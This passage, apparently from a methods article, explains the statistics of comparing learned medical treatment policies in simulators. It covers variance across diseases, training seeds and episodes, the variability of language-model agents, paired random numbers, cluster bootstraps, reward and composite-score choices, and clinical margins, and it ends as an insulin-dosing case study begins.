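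Researchers can get the standard error without estimating the three parts separately. They average the difference within each of the E diseases, take the standard deviation of those averages and divide by √E. This works because the averages contain the noise from training and from episodes. Separate estimates are useful mainly for planning what to repeat.

### Ten patients for 1,000 days

Simulating ten patients for 1,000 days each produces 10,000 days of glucose readings, but from only ten physiologies. Suppose a new policy's gain in time in range varies between patients with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and from day to day within a patient with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the average gain is √(144/10 + 100/10,000), or 3.80 points. Treating every day as independent would understate it as 0.16. Simulating 100 patients for one day each would reduce the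 standard error to 1.56 points with a hundredth of the simulated days.

The same limit applies outside medicine. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, tested robots on randomly arranged furniture. They show that repeating attempts on each arrangement can't reduce the variance of the average result below the variance between arrangements divided by the number of arrangements.

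Testing one trained policy on 1,000 episodes has a similar limit. The episodes show how well that policy does, which may be enough if a hospital would install it unchanged. They don't show what a second training run would produce, so they can't support a claim about the training method or about a policy that developers plan to retrain on local data.

A study can measure one source of variation carefully and leave another untested. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) compares methods over five training seeds, treats the seed rather than the episode as the unit of evidence, and keeps every run, including one that collapsed. But its diabetes test uses only one virtual adolescent and one meal scenario. Its confidence intervals therefore describe how much results would vary if the policy were retrained for that adolescent. As the paper acknowledges,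 they don't cover other patients.

### A simulated year in an echo laboratory

Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, studied a decision about staff and rooms instead of treatment, but their comparison has the same structure. They used one week of records, covering 184 patients, from a laboratory that performs heart ultrasounds at a children's hospital at Stanford to build a simulator of a working day with 38 appointments, seven rooms and six sonographers. In the simulator, some patients don't come, others arrive early or late, and examinations vary in length.

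Sun and colleagues trained a policy to assign waiting patients to rooms and sonographers, using 30,000 simulated days, then tested it on 365 more. They ran four written rules on the same 365 days with the same random events. Average waiting time was about the same under the learned policy as under the best rule, which serves on-time patients first, then late ones, then early ones. When they gave the learned policy the situations that had arisen under this rule, it made the same decisions as the rule all day on more than 80% of days. It did worse after the 5 p.m. closing time, when it accumulated larger penalties for unfinished work.

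The 365 days are repeated draws of one representative day, so they measure how a policy performs under different arrivals, absences and examination lengths. That is enough to compare the written rules in this simulator, because a rule has no training run to repeat. The learned policy, however, was trained in one simulator with one seed. Sun and colleagues state that the 365 days do not address whether retraining would yield "a policy of meaningfully different quality". They cite the cost of training and leave variation between seeds as an open limitation.

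The tie between the learned policy and the best rule is therefore a finding about one trained network. Another run might have learned to clear the evening backlog, or might have done worse all day. Sun and colleagues say that several training seeds, a redesigned reward and more baselines would help show whether the tie comes from the problem or from their algorithm. They understandably stopped at one seed, since a single training run used about 82 times as many simulated days as the whole test. But testing the same network on more days would not have been a substitute for training it again with other seeds.

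More test days did help with a narrower question, because it concerned one fixed policy in one simulator. In a version of the laboratory with unlimited rooms and staff, the rules left nobody waiting, while the learned policy occasionally made a poor choice. The resulting waits were too short to distinguish from zero over 365 days, so Sun and colleagues ran 10,000 days.

Further tests varied the share of absent patients from 10% to 40%, the length of examinations and the spread of arrival times, without retraining the learned policy. The learned policy and the best rule responded similarly. These tests cover part of the environment layer, but the appointment schedule stayed the same and every starting value came from the same week.

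### How training runs change the ranking

Reinforcement learning results are known to vary between training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one method on a simulated running robot, all with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), even though both groups used the same method.

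Three runs may be too few to rank the methods. *CRAX* (2026) compares safety-constrained learning methods on eight tasks with three seeds and with twenty. At three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so the ranking was unclear. The average interval narrowed from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. But on two tasks the interval was wider at twenty seeds than at three, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next seventeen did not. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that results vary little between runs.

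Halving the gap between two methods roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that its own language-model training needs about 16 runs per method to detect a five-point gain and 99 to detect a two-point gain, which implies a standard deviation of five points between runs. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and environment. This is difficult because the top methods may be nearly tied. Showing that CQL beats EpiCare's standard of care by almost 40 points takes far fewer runs.

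Early cancer trials look for the highest dose with acceptable side effects. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained a policy to raise, keep or lower the dose after each group of patients, and compared it with four established trial designs. Each episode is a whole simulated trial. With a penalty for toxic reactions, the policies from five training seeds found the right dose in about 53.8% to 58.1% of 5,000 simulated trials. Sampling error with that many trials is about 0.7 percentage points, so most of the spread came from training.

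The ranking was the same in all five runs, because all four established designs scored between 58.8% and 59.6%, above the best run. Yuan also trained policies without the penalty. One version averaged 60.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between seeds, so a single training run could easily have scored below the best established design's 59.6%. The established designs have no training variation, but Yuan simulated each of them only once, so their scores also contain sampling error, and the 0.8-point range among them is about the size of that error. The difference in safety was clearer, with the penalised policies causing an average of 6.5 to 7.0 toxic reactions per trial and the established designs 8.2 to 8.4.

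Policies with similar scores can recommend different treatments. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) examines a sepsis policy trained from several random starting points. The recommended fluid doses changed little between runs, but the vasopressor doses varied. When the reward covered a longer period, the recommendations varied more, even though the policies' estimated values were similar. Retraining such a policy could change a hospital's drug recommendations without a noticeable change in the average score.

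Tuning is another source of variation, and adding seeds does not account for it. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that when researchers try only a few settings, the results can depend more on which settings they tried than on which seeds they used. In its continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to stabilize. Training a poorly tuned method a hundred times gives a precise estimate of its performance at those settings, but not of how well it could perform with better tuning.

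### Repeated runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed during a test, so researchers repeat its run on each patient instead of its training. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, in which an agent reads a virtual health-record system and places orders. The researchers ran each task five times with identical inputs and compared the orders as well as the pass or fail results. They tested two small open models at two settings of temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word.

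At the higher temperature, the larger model placed an order in at least one of five runs on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not others. On 28, it changed the clinical content, such as a test code, a recorded value or a dose. The benchmark failed all five runs on 22 of the 43 tasks, so its score did not show the differences there. At the lower temperature, the model's orders varied on 11 of 21 tasks.

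These rates are weak evidence about stronger agents. Both models were small and compressed to run on local hardware, and neither changed the clinical substance of its orders on any task it passed in every run. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that such variation exists and that the score can miss it, but they don't claim that the rates generalise. They also note that the share of tasks with any disagreement cannot fall as runs are added. The share of pairs of runs that disagree doesn't have this problem, so it can be compared between studies with different numbers of runs.

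Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. The two models were exactly reproducible when they handled one request at a time, but when other requests were running at the same time, four of twelve test conditions gave more than one answer over 20 calls. Fixing the sampling seed doesn't help either, because five runs with the same seed repeat a single draw and hide variation that patients would encounter.

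Larger models can have very stable average scores and still answer individual cases differently from run to run. Averaging over many questions removes this variation, but it still matters to each patient. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about patient records. The standard deviation of the average score was at most 0.4 points, yet the model gave the same set of answers in all five runs on only 29.7% to 74.9% of questions, depending on the benchmark and how the model received its evidence.

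The average also varies more between runs on harder cases. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports ten runs of each system on the records of people with myeloma, a blood cancer. The agent agreed with an expert consensus 79.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. On the most complex questions, agreement fell to 65.1% and the standard deviation rose to 2.2. The next-best system overall scored 76.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The average gap between the two systems was 3.5 points, but a single run of each would typically have shown a gap of about 1.5 to 5.5 points.

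If a language model also grades the agent, the grader adds its own variation. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, measures this by scoring the same transcripts three times. The pass rate varied by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and 90.2% to 94.0% of consultations kept the same verdict. The grading was fairly stable, but rescoring transcripts doesn't measure how much the agent varies when it repeats a consultation, and most of the benchmark's comparisons use one consultation per model and case.

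None of these four studies follows a simulated patient who responds to treatment. Sampling may have a larger effect in that setting. In DiabAgent, every dose changes the readings the model uses for later decisions, so one unusual dose on the first morning could alter the rest of the episode. Running the model several times on the same virtual patient, with the same meals and sensor errors, would isolate the effect of sampling.

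Repeated answers from one model are also no substitute for answers from a group of clinicians. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 11 of 12 models had a median decision entropy of zero over ten queries per case, so they usually gave the same answer all ten times. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. A model can be consistent on a case that divides doctors, so low run-to-run variance is not evidence that its choice is uncontroversial.

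### Dividing a fixed budget

With a budget of 32 training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each, the invented values from the earlier example give these results:

| Diseases (E) | Training runs per disease (K) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10.04 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.66 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 32 | 1 | 2.00 |

Spreading the runs over more diseases always helps if adding a disease requires no extra resources. *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* (2019) restates Birattari's 2004 finding on algorithm testing that, when problem instances are unlimited, the best use of N runs is one run on each of N instances.

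New diseases usually do cost something, because researchers have to generate training data and tune each method again. Let c_env be the cost of preparing one disease, c_train the cost of one training run and c_episode the cost of one test episode. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

K = (s_train / s_env) × √(c_env / c_train)

N = (s_episode / s_train) × √(c_train / c_episode)

Suppose preparing a disease costs as much as 16 training runs, and one training run costs as much as 10,000 test episodes. Then K = (5/10) × 4 = 2 and N = (60/5) × 100 = 1,200, so the researchers should train twice per disease, test each policy on about 1,200 patients, and spend the rest of the budget on more diseases. If K is below one, they should train once per disease.

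The standard deviations have to come from a pilot. It needs at least two training runs on each of several diseases, because with only one, a bad training run looks the same as a disease on which the method does badly. It should also test each saved policy more than once. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this for two kinds of agent searching small mazes, with 30 training seeds each. Detecting a ten-point gap in final success required 11 paired seeds, and a five-point gap required 43. Testing every trained agent three times instead of once lowered the 43 only to 36, because most of the variation came from training.

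The best plan can change with the outcome measure. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, a yes-or-no result based on a threshold. About 76% of the variation in that result was evaluation noise, and detecting a ten-point gap required 93 seeds. For this measure, testing each agent three times did help, cutting the number of seeds to 46. A treatment study that counts how many trained policies reach a safety threshold may face the same problem.

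Some simulators have a fixed set of patients, so researchers can't simply add more. Extra training runs then make the comparison more precise for those patients but don't extend it to others. In the maze study, measuring the gap to within five points took 21 seeds for the fixed set of test mazes and 178 for mazes in general. Adding test mazes would have been much more efficient than adding seeds.

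When testing a language-model agent, researchers divide the budget among patients, repeated runs and, if a model does the grading, repeated scoring. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) shows this trade-off for question answering, where a fixed token budget covered 446 questions with two runs each and one reading of the evidence per run. A third run per question reduced this to 298 questions, and five readings instead of one reduced it to 174.

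Running an agent once on each of many patients is the most efficient way to estimate an average, as *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) shows for programming agents. But a single run can't show whether the agent would treat the same patient differently on another run. To measure both the average and this variation, researchers can run the agent once on every simulated patient and several more times on a random subset.

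## Judging a difference when outcomes vary widely

Repeated runs show how precisely a study has measured the difference between two policies, but even a precise measurement can be of the wrong outcome, or of a difference too small to matter to any patient.

### The training reward and the clinical end point

Every learned policy already has an outcome measure, its return, which is calculated from the rewards it receives. These rewards usually follow one of three designs, and *medR* (2026) uses all three as baselines. An outcome reward is +100 if the patient survives to discharge, −100 if the patient dies, and 0 before then. A process reward scores each step by how the patient's condition changes, for example by the organ-failure score in sepsis. A mixed reward is a weighted sum of the two.

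Developers choose a reward partly for how well a program can learn from it. A reward that arrives once per patient gives little information about which treatments helped. For mechanical ventilation, the *medR* team considered a published reward based on days without a ventilator, found that it gave too few signals in their patients, and used another. Ease of learning is a sensible reason to choose a training signal, but it has little to do with what matters to patients.

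Judging both policies by the reward used in training favours the learned one. Suppose the reward subtracts a point whenever the organ-failure score rises. The learned policy is trained to avoid that penalty, but the clinicians who wrote the protocol wanted patients to survive, and may have accepted a brief rise in the score to achieve it. Comparing returns then judges the protocol by a goal its writers did not have. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that policies that learn from fixed records depend heavily on the reward, so the choice of reward can also determine which policy scores better. In Yuan's simulated cancer trials, for example, the learned policy outperformed the established designs only when trained without a penalty for toxic reactions.

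Comparing policies on clinical end points, such as survival at 90 days, remission or hours of dangerously low blood pressure, and reporting the return separately avoids a bias toward the learned policy. The bias comes from terms and weights in the return that only the learned policy was trained to fit. Judging a policy on survival is fair even if it was trained on survival, because the protocol's writers also wanted patients to survive.

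Researchers also have to decide when to measure the outcome. In the twenty-step sepsis simulator, a death scores −1 and a patient still in hospital at the end scores 0, so a policy that only delays a death until after step twenty gains a point. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, show a similar effect in a standard test where a program drives a car up a hill. When they ended episodes after 200 steps instead of 10,000, the average looked better and the runs looked more alike, because the cutoff had shortened the worst episodes. A researcher who chooses the time point after seeing the results can choose which policy wins, and MedGym's comparison of fixed and adaptive timing would have allowed this.

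### Weights in a composite score

A composite score combines several outcomes into one number, and its weights can decide which policy scores higher. Suppose policy A brings 90% of patients into remission and causes a serious adverse event in 4%, while policy B achieves 84% and 1%. If a remission adds 100 points and an adverse event subtracts 100, as in EpiCare, A scores 90 − 4 = 86 and B scores 84 − 1 = 83. If an adverse event subtracts 300, A scores 78 and B scores 81. A scores higher only if one adverse event counts for less than two remissions. This break-even point is more useful to report than either score, because clinicians can judge whether an adverse event should count for more or less than that. The choice of weights matters in the same way for any single index, including the 100-point glucose score in DiabAgent.

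Zhao argues that studies should treat sensitivity to the reward as a primary analysis. If a small change in the reward weights produces a very different policy, the study has found a problem with its objective and hasn't shown which policy is best. Rescoring the finished policies with new weights takes little computation and shows whether their ranking holds. Retraining them with the new weights takes much more, but it shows which policy a hospital with different priorities would have received.

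Some outcomes shouldn't have a weight. Zhao warns against representing a firm clinical prohibition only as a large penalty, because training can produce a policy that breaks the prohibition in return for gains on other outcomes. With a penalty of 1,000 points, a policy will still accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of the forbidden event for any gain above one point. A rule that blocks the action prevents this.

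### Rare harm behind a good average

Suppose policy A gives 995 of 1,000 patients a return of 80 and the other five a return of −100 because of a serious adverse event. Policy B gives every patient 78. A has the higher average return, 79.1 against 78, although it seriously harms five patients and B harms none.

The simplest remedy is to report the adverse-event rate next to the average, but measuring rare events takes many patients. If a policy causes no adverse events in 1,000 episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, since a policy with that rate would cause none in 1,000 episodes about 5% of the time. EpiCare's best learned policy and its coded clinician had rates of 20 and 31 per 10,000, and telling those rates apart takes about 33,000 patients per policy at the usual 80% power.

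A second measure is the mean of the worst 5% of episodes, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk. In the example, the worst 50 episodes under A are the five disasters and 45 ordinary ones, and their mean is 62. Under B the mean is 78, so the ranking reverses. The measure works only when outcomes are graded. If the outcome is survival and 20% of patients die under both policies, the worst 5% of episodes all end in death and the two policies score the same.

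Researchers can also show the whole distribution of outcomes. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. With simulated patients, the left end of the curve shows how many do very badly. If one policy's curve is above the other's everywhere, that policy is the clear choice. If the curves cross, which policy is better depends on the threshold, and a single average would hide this.

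A policy can also harm one group of patients while raising average survival. Suppose it raises survival by 4 points in patients with healthy kidneys, who make up 90% of the cohort, and lowers it by 10 points in the 10% with kidney disease. The average gain is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points. A test with 1,000 patients includes only about 100 with kidney disease, so the uncertainty in that group is roughly three times as large as in the whole cohort. Zhao points out that when estimates are noisy, finding equal results across groups is not evidence that the effects are equal. In a simulator, researchers can generate as many patients with kidney disease as they need, but the result is informative only if the simulator also models how kidney disease changes the response to treatment.

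### Giving every policy the same patients

When two policies treat separate groups of simulated patients, part of the difference between them arises because one group was sicker or less lucky. Common random numbers remove much of this noise by giving both policies the same patients and the same chance events. If A and B are the outcomes of one patient under the two policies, then

Var(A − B) = Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)

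The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two outcomes rise and fall together. If the two policies are tested on separate patients, it is zero and the two variances add. If they are tested on the same patients, it is usually positive, because very sick patients tend to do badly under both policies and mildly ill ones to do well.

Cornejo, Mayorga and Hassmiller Lich (2014), in *Creating Common Patients and Evaluating Individual Results*, follow one simulated person in a model of bowel cancer and screening. Without common random numbers, the person dies of cancer at 87.6 in the run with ordinary care and of other causes at 76.3 in the run with a screening campaign. The campaign appears to shorten the person's life by eleven years, but the difference arises because the two runs used different random draws for the person's life history. With common random numbers, the person develops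 the same growths at 42 and 68.2 in both runs. The campaign leads to an extra screening at 60 and the detection of the second growth at 70, and the person lives to 89.5, which is 1.9 years longer than with ordinary care.

The saving in patients can be large. Suppose 78% of patients survive under one policy and 80% under the other, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With separate patients, the number for each policy is

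n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The middle bracket is the sum of the two variances, 0.1716 + 0.16 = 0.3316, and the divisor is the square of the difference.

Suppose both policies treat the same patients and the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance is 0.8 × √(0.1716 × 0.16) = 0.1326, so the variance of the difference falls to 0.3316 − 2 × 0.1326 = 0.0665. Replacing the bracket with this number gives about 1,300 pairs, or 2,600 episodes instead of 13,000.

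A correlation of 0.8 is a strong assumption. It means the two policies lead to different outcomes for only about 6.7% of patients, with 4.3% surviving only under the better policy and 2.3% only under the worse one. With separate draws, a randomly matched pair of patients would have different outcomes 33% of the time. Outcomes may match this closely for two policies that often choose similar treatments, but probably not for random dosing and a careful protocol.

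According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025), if two outcomes vary about equally and have a correlation of ρ, r paired runs are worth about r/(1 − ρ) separate ones, which is a five-fold gain at ρ = 0.8. Sharma tested this in an economic simulator by training tax policies with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one training objective, the estimated change in wealth inequality had a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027 in the paired analysis and from −0.097 to 0.018 when the runs were treated as separate, so only the paired analysis showed that inequality had fallen.

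Pairing helps only if the analysis uses the pairs. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers often draw a separate interval around each method's average and look for overlap. This test can miss real differences because each interval includes the variation that the two methods share. Computing the difference within each pair, and then an interval for the average difference, avoids the problem.

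### When pairing fails

Two runs with the same seed don't necessarily share the same chance events. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain why in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, using a small model of an infection. A random-number generator turns its seed into a fixed list of numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs a number. In the run without a vaccine, the first number leads to person 1 being infected, the second sets the length of the incubation period, and the third determines whether person 2 catches the infection. In the run where person 1 is vaccinated, the first number no longer leads to infection, so the program skips the incubation step and uses the second number for person 2. Person 2's outcome may therefore change even though the vaccine had no effect on that person.

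Treatment policies cause the same problem when one orders an extra blood test, whose measurement error uses up a random number, or cures a patient a week early and skips that week's draws. In Cornejo and colleagues' model, just checking whether a person was eligible for the campaign put all later events out of step. Patterson and colleagues describe a version that affects learned policies. Two neural networks of different sizes need different numbers of random draws to set their starting weights, so if one seed controls the whole program, the two policies start from different situations.

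Almost all of the variance reduction can be lost if the random numbers are only partly synchronised. Cornejo and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Murphy and colleagues in which full synchronisation cut the variance by 93.7% and partial synchronisation cut it by only 5.6%. The averages stay valid because each policy still faces a fair sample of chance events, but the comparison is less precise, and claims about what would have happened to a particular patient are less reliable.

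Cornejo and colleagues use a separate stream of random numbers for each process, such as the growth of new lesions or the person's decisions about screening, and determine as many events as possible before the run begins. Within a stream, the same number can still be used for different events in different runs, so Buffalo and colleagues compute each number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "patient 17, day 3, response to antibiotic". The order of events then doesn't affect the numbers. To check for faults, they suggest simulating a placebo that changes only the number of random draws, which should give exactly the same results as no treatment.

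This approach requires someone to decide which events count as the same. Suppose one policy gives drug A on day 3 and the other gives drug B. If the patient's response uses the same random number under both drugs, anyone cured by the weaker drug would also be cured by the stronger one. If each drug has its own number, the two responses are independent. This choice doesn't affect the average results, but it changes the share of patients who do worse under the new policy. Buffalo and colleagues treat it as a modelling assumption that software can't determine, so a statement such as "2.3% of patients would die only under the new policy" is much weaker evidence than the difference in survival rates.

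Pairing can also make a comparison less precise. If one policy does best with severely ill patients and the other with mildly ill ones, their outcomes may be negatively correlated, and the covariance term then increases the variance of the difference. In the survival example, a correlation of −0.3 would raise the requirement from 6,500 patients per policy to about 8,500 pairs. A pilot of a few hundred pairs is usually enough to estimate the correlation and decide whether to pair.

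### Intervals that keep clusters together

A bootstrap interval measures uncertainty by reusing the data. In the basic version, described by Patterson and colleagues, a researcher with n results draws n of them at random, allowing repeats, and computes the average. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. The method assumes little about how the data are distributed, so it suits outcomes that mix many good results with a few disasters.

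Because episodes from the same disease or the same trained policy are not independent, the researcher should resample whole clusters. For a test on eight diseases, the steps are:

1. Draw eight diseases at random from the eight, allowing repeats, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the training runs and all the paired episodes that belong to each disease drawn.
3. Compute the average difference between the policies.
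4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The right cluster to resample depends on the claim. For a claim about one fixed policy and one simulated disease, the cluster is the patient, with all of that patient's days kept together. For video-game benchmarks, Agarwal and colleagues instead keep every task and resample the training runs within each one. Their interval shows how much the result would change if someone repeated the training on the same tasks. It doesn't cover new tasks, so in a treatment study it would leave out the variation between diseases.

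One cluster can matter a great deal. In EpiCare, the TD3+BC policy led the coded clinician by an average of 13 points across eight diseases but trailed by 24 points on the third disease. If we generously assume that its lead was the same on each of the other seven, that lead was 18.3 points. About a third of the bootstrap samples would then leave out the third disease, and about 7% would include it three or more times, so the bootstrap interval would run from about 2.5 to 18.3 points. The standard formula based on the t-distribution gives a wider interval, from about 0.5 to 25.5, and any real variation among the other seven diseases would widen it further. The 13-point lead is therefore compatible with almost no advantage on diseases in general.

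The two methods disagree because eight clusters are too few for either to be reliable. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which ten runs of a learning method all did well, although about 5% of its runs fail badly. Ten runs will include no failures about 60% of the time, and most of the intervals they computed from this sample missed the true average. No formula can account for failures that aren't in the sample, and in this case it took about 20 to 30 runs to describe the method's performance properly.

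### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues looked for a summary that gives narrower intervals from few runs. They trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of those runs to see how much published scores could vary. The usual summary, the median over games, became reliable only with 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had used three to five. One method that had looked worse than another in published results was probably the better of the two.

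"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A few extreme scores can't distort it, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. This makes it useful for comparing learning methods across many games, some trivially easy and others almost impossible.

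In medicine, the discarded lowest quarter may contain the patients who matter most. Across the eight EpiCare diseases, the interquartile mean would drop the two lowest and the two highest differences. Under the same assumption of equal leads on the other seven, TD3+BC's advantage would rise from 13 points to 18.3, because the disease on which patients fared worse than under ordinary care would no longer count. The problem is worse when the measure is applied to individual patients, because a policy could kill up to a quarter of them without lowering its score. Patterson and colleagues raise a similar objection to using it for training runs. In nearly every environment they tested, a small share of DQN runs failed catastrophically, and discarding those runs hides a weakness of DQN.

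Agarwal and colleagues also report how likely one method is to beat another on a randomly chosen task. On one benchmark, several published improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of holding on a given task. The equivalent for treatment is the share of simulated patients who do better under the new policy. This measure is easy to understand but ignores the size of the effect, so a policy that makes 90% of patients slightly better and kills the other 10% would score 90%.

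### Choosing the best of several policies

Studies often train several policies and compare the best one with the protocol. The best policy's score is usually too high, because the policy that scores highest tends to be lucky as well as good. Suppose seven policies are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of one point. The highest of the seven averages will exceed the true value by about 1.35 points on average. This bias is small compared with the 39-point lead that EpiCare's best learned policy had over the clinician, but it could account for much of a two-point lead.

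With a simulator, researchers can correct for selection bias with little extra effort. They can pick the best policy on one cohort, test it on newly generated patients, and report only the second result. If the claim covers diseases in general, the second test also needs new diseases.

Sometimes a claim is about the whole procedure of training several versions of a policy and keeping the best. Patterson and colleagues suggest resampling the runs of every version many times and choosing the best version again in each sample, which shows how much the choice varies. The best score in each sample is still partly luck, so a fresh test gives a better estimate of how the chosen policy performs.

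Selection can also happen within a single training run. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers reported the highest score a method reached at any point in training, while others reported the final score. Most of the apparent gains of two methods over an older one came from this difference in reporting.

Comparing every policy with the protocol raises the chance of a false positive. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the survival example, it would raise the number of pairs needed from 1,300 to about 2,100. Patterson and colleagues prefer to plan fewer comparisons.

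### Significance when patients cost nothing

Patients are scarce in a clinical trial, so a statistically significant difference is usually fairly large. But researchers can simulate as many patients as they want. With a million pairs and the same correlation of 0.8, a difference in survival of 0.05 percentage points, or five patients in 10,000, is significant at the 5% level.

White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, point out that modellers can obtain any p-value they like by choosing the number of runs. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two policies were really equal. Their main example is a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed on rocky reefs. The modellers ran each of three rules for how lobsters hunt 8,000 times and found a difference with a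 p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. When they compared the results by eye, they concluded that the hunting rule hardly mattered. By the usual conversion, that test result from 24,000 runs means that the rule explained only about half of one percent of the variation.

White and colleagues also object that the test starts from the hypothesis of no difference, which nobody believes. The programmer wrote different rules into the model and knows that they will give different results. Two treatment policies will also give different results unless one has learned to copy the other, so a significant result mainly confirms that the simulation was large enough. Troitzsch, in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, likewise argues that the size of an effect matters much more than its existence. Confidence intervals are still useful because they show the size of the difference and how precisely the study has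 measured it.

Some researchers limit the cohort to the size of a real trial. *In-silico* trials, which test a treatment on simulated patients, often calculate sample size the way clinical trials do. *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights* tested a device that closes off a bulge in a brain artery. Based on the literature, the team expected success in 85% of patients with the device and 70% with conventional treatment. Detecting that difference with 90% power takes 82 patients, and they planned for 90 in case some simulations had to be thrown out. Limiting the cohort keeps trivial differences from reaching significance, but only by making the measurement less precise. It also bases the cohort size on the difference the team expected, which may be larger than the smallest difference that would matter.

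*Optimal Combinations of Chemotherapy and Radiotherapy in Low-Grade Gliomas*, a study of brain tumours, first compared three groups with a total of 3,000 virtual patients, and every difference in survival had a p-value below 10⁻⁴. The researchers then simulated 20 trials of 80 patients each to estimate how many patients a real trial would need. Small simulated trials help show whether a hospital could detect an effect, but not whether the effect is worth having.

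### A margin fixed in advance

When a simulator can supply unlimited patients, it is better to decide before the test how large a difference would matter, which is called the margin of clinical importance. White and colleagues likewise recommend that ecological modellers decide beforehand what size of change would be ecologically significant. In medicine, clinicians and patients should set the margin in units they understand, such as percentage points of survival rather than points of return. Zhao asks studies to document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, and they should record the margin there too.

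Researchers then compare the whole 95% interval with the margin. In the table, the margin is two percentage points and the difference is the AI policy's survival minus the protocol's.

| Interval for the difference in survival | Conclusion about the AI policy |
|---|---|
| +2.4 to +3.6 points | Superior |
| +0.3 to +0.7 points | Not worse |
| −0.9 to +2.8 points | Not worse |
| −3.1 to +1.5 points | Undecided |
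| −4.2 to −2.6 points | Worse |

The AI policy is superior only if the whole interval lies above +2, not worse if the whole interval lies above −2, and worse if the whole interval lies below −2. Otherwise the result is undecided. The second row would count as a statistically significant win in most papers, but here it shows only that the AI policy is about as good as the protocol, which may still be a reason to use it if it is cheaper or easier to follow. In the third row, superiority is undecided, and a larger test could settle it.

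This standard is stricter than the earlier calculation, which required only a difference above zero. If the AI policy's true advantage is exactly two points, no number of patients will reliably show that it is superior. If the true advantage is four points, about 1,300 pairs with a correlation of 0.8 give an 80% chance of showing superiority. About the same number would show that the policy is not worse when the two are truly equal. An undecided result may also come from too few diseases or training runs.

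Harms need their own margins, usually much smaller ones. Suppose clinicians would accept a new policy only if it causes at most five more serious adverse events per 10,000 patients than the protocol, and both policies actually cause 20 per 10,000. Showing that the new policy is within this margin takes about 125,000 separate patients per policy. No hospital trial of a dosing rule could enrol that many, but a simulator can generate them.

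## A worked case: insulin dosing

Insulin dosing suits a point-by-point check because its simulators are well developed and its usual rules are easy to code. DiabAgent, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, is a good example to examine. Its best language model beat OpenAPS, the open-source pump software, by 2.35 points on a 100-point score.

### The simulator and its 212 tasks

DiabetSim, the simulator behind DiabAgent, uses glucose and insulin equations that Deichmann and colleagues published in 2023. These equations account for physical activity, which the UVA/Padova model leaves out. DiabetSim has eight types of patient, who differ in body mass and in how much their glucose tends to rise in the early morning. Each patient's sensitivity to insulin also changes from day to day. The simulated sensors can drift or lose their signal, and the pumps can deliver less insulin than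 the policy's dose. DiabetSim stores a patient's prescribed settings separately from the patient's physiology, so the settings can be wrong for that patient.

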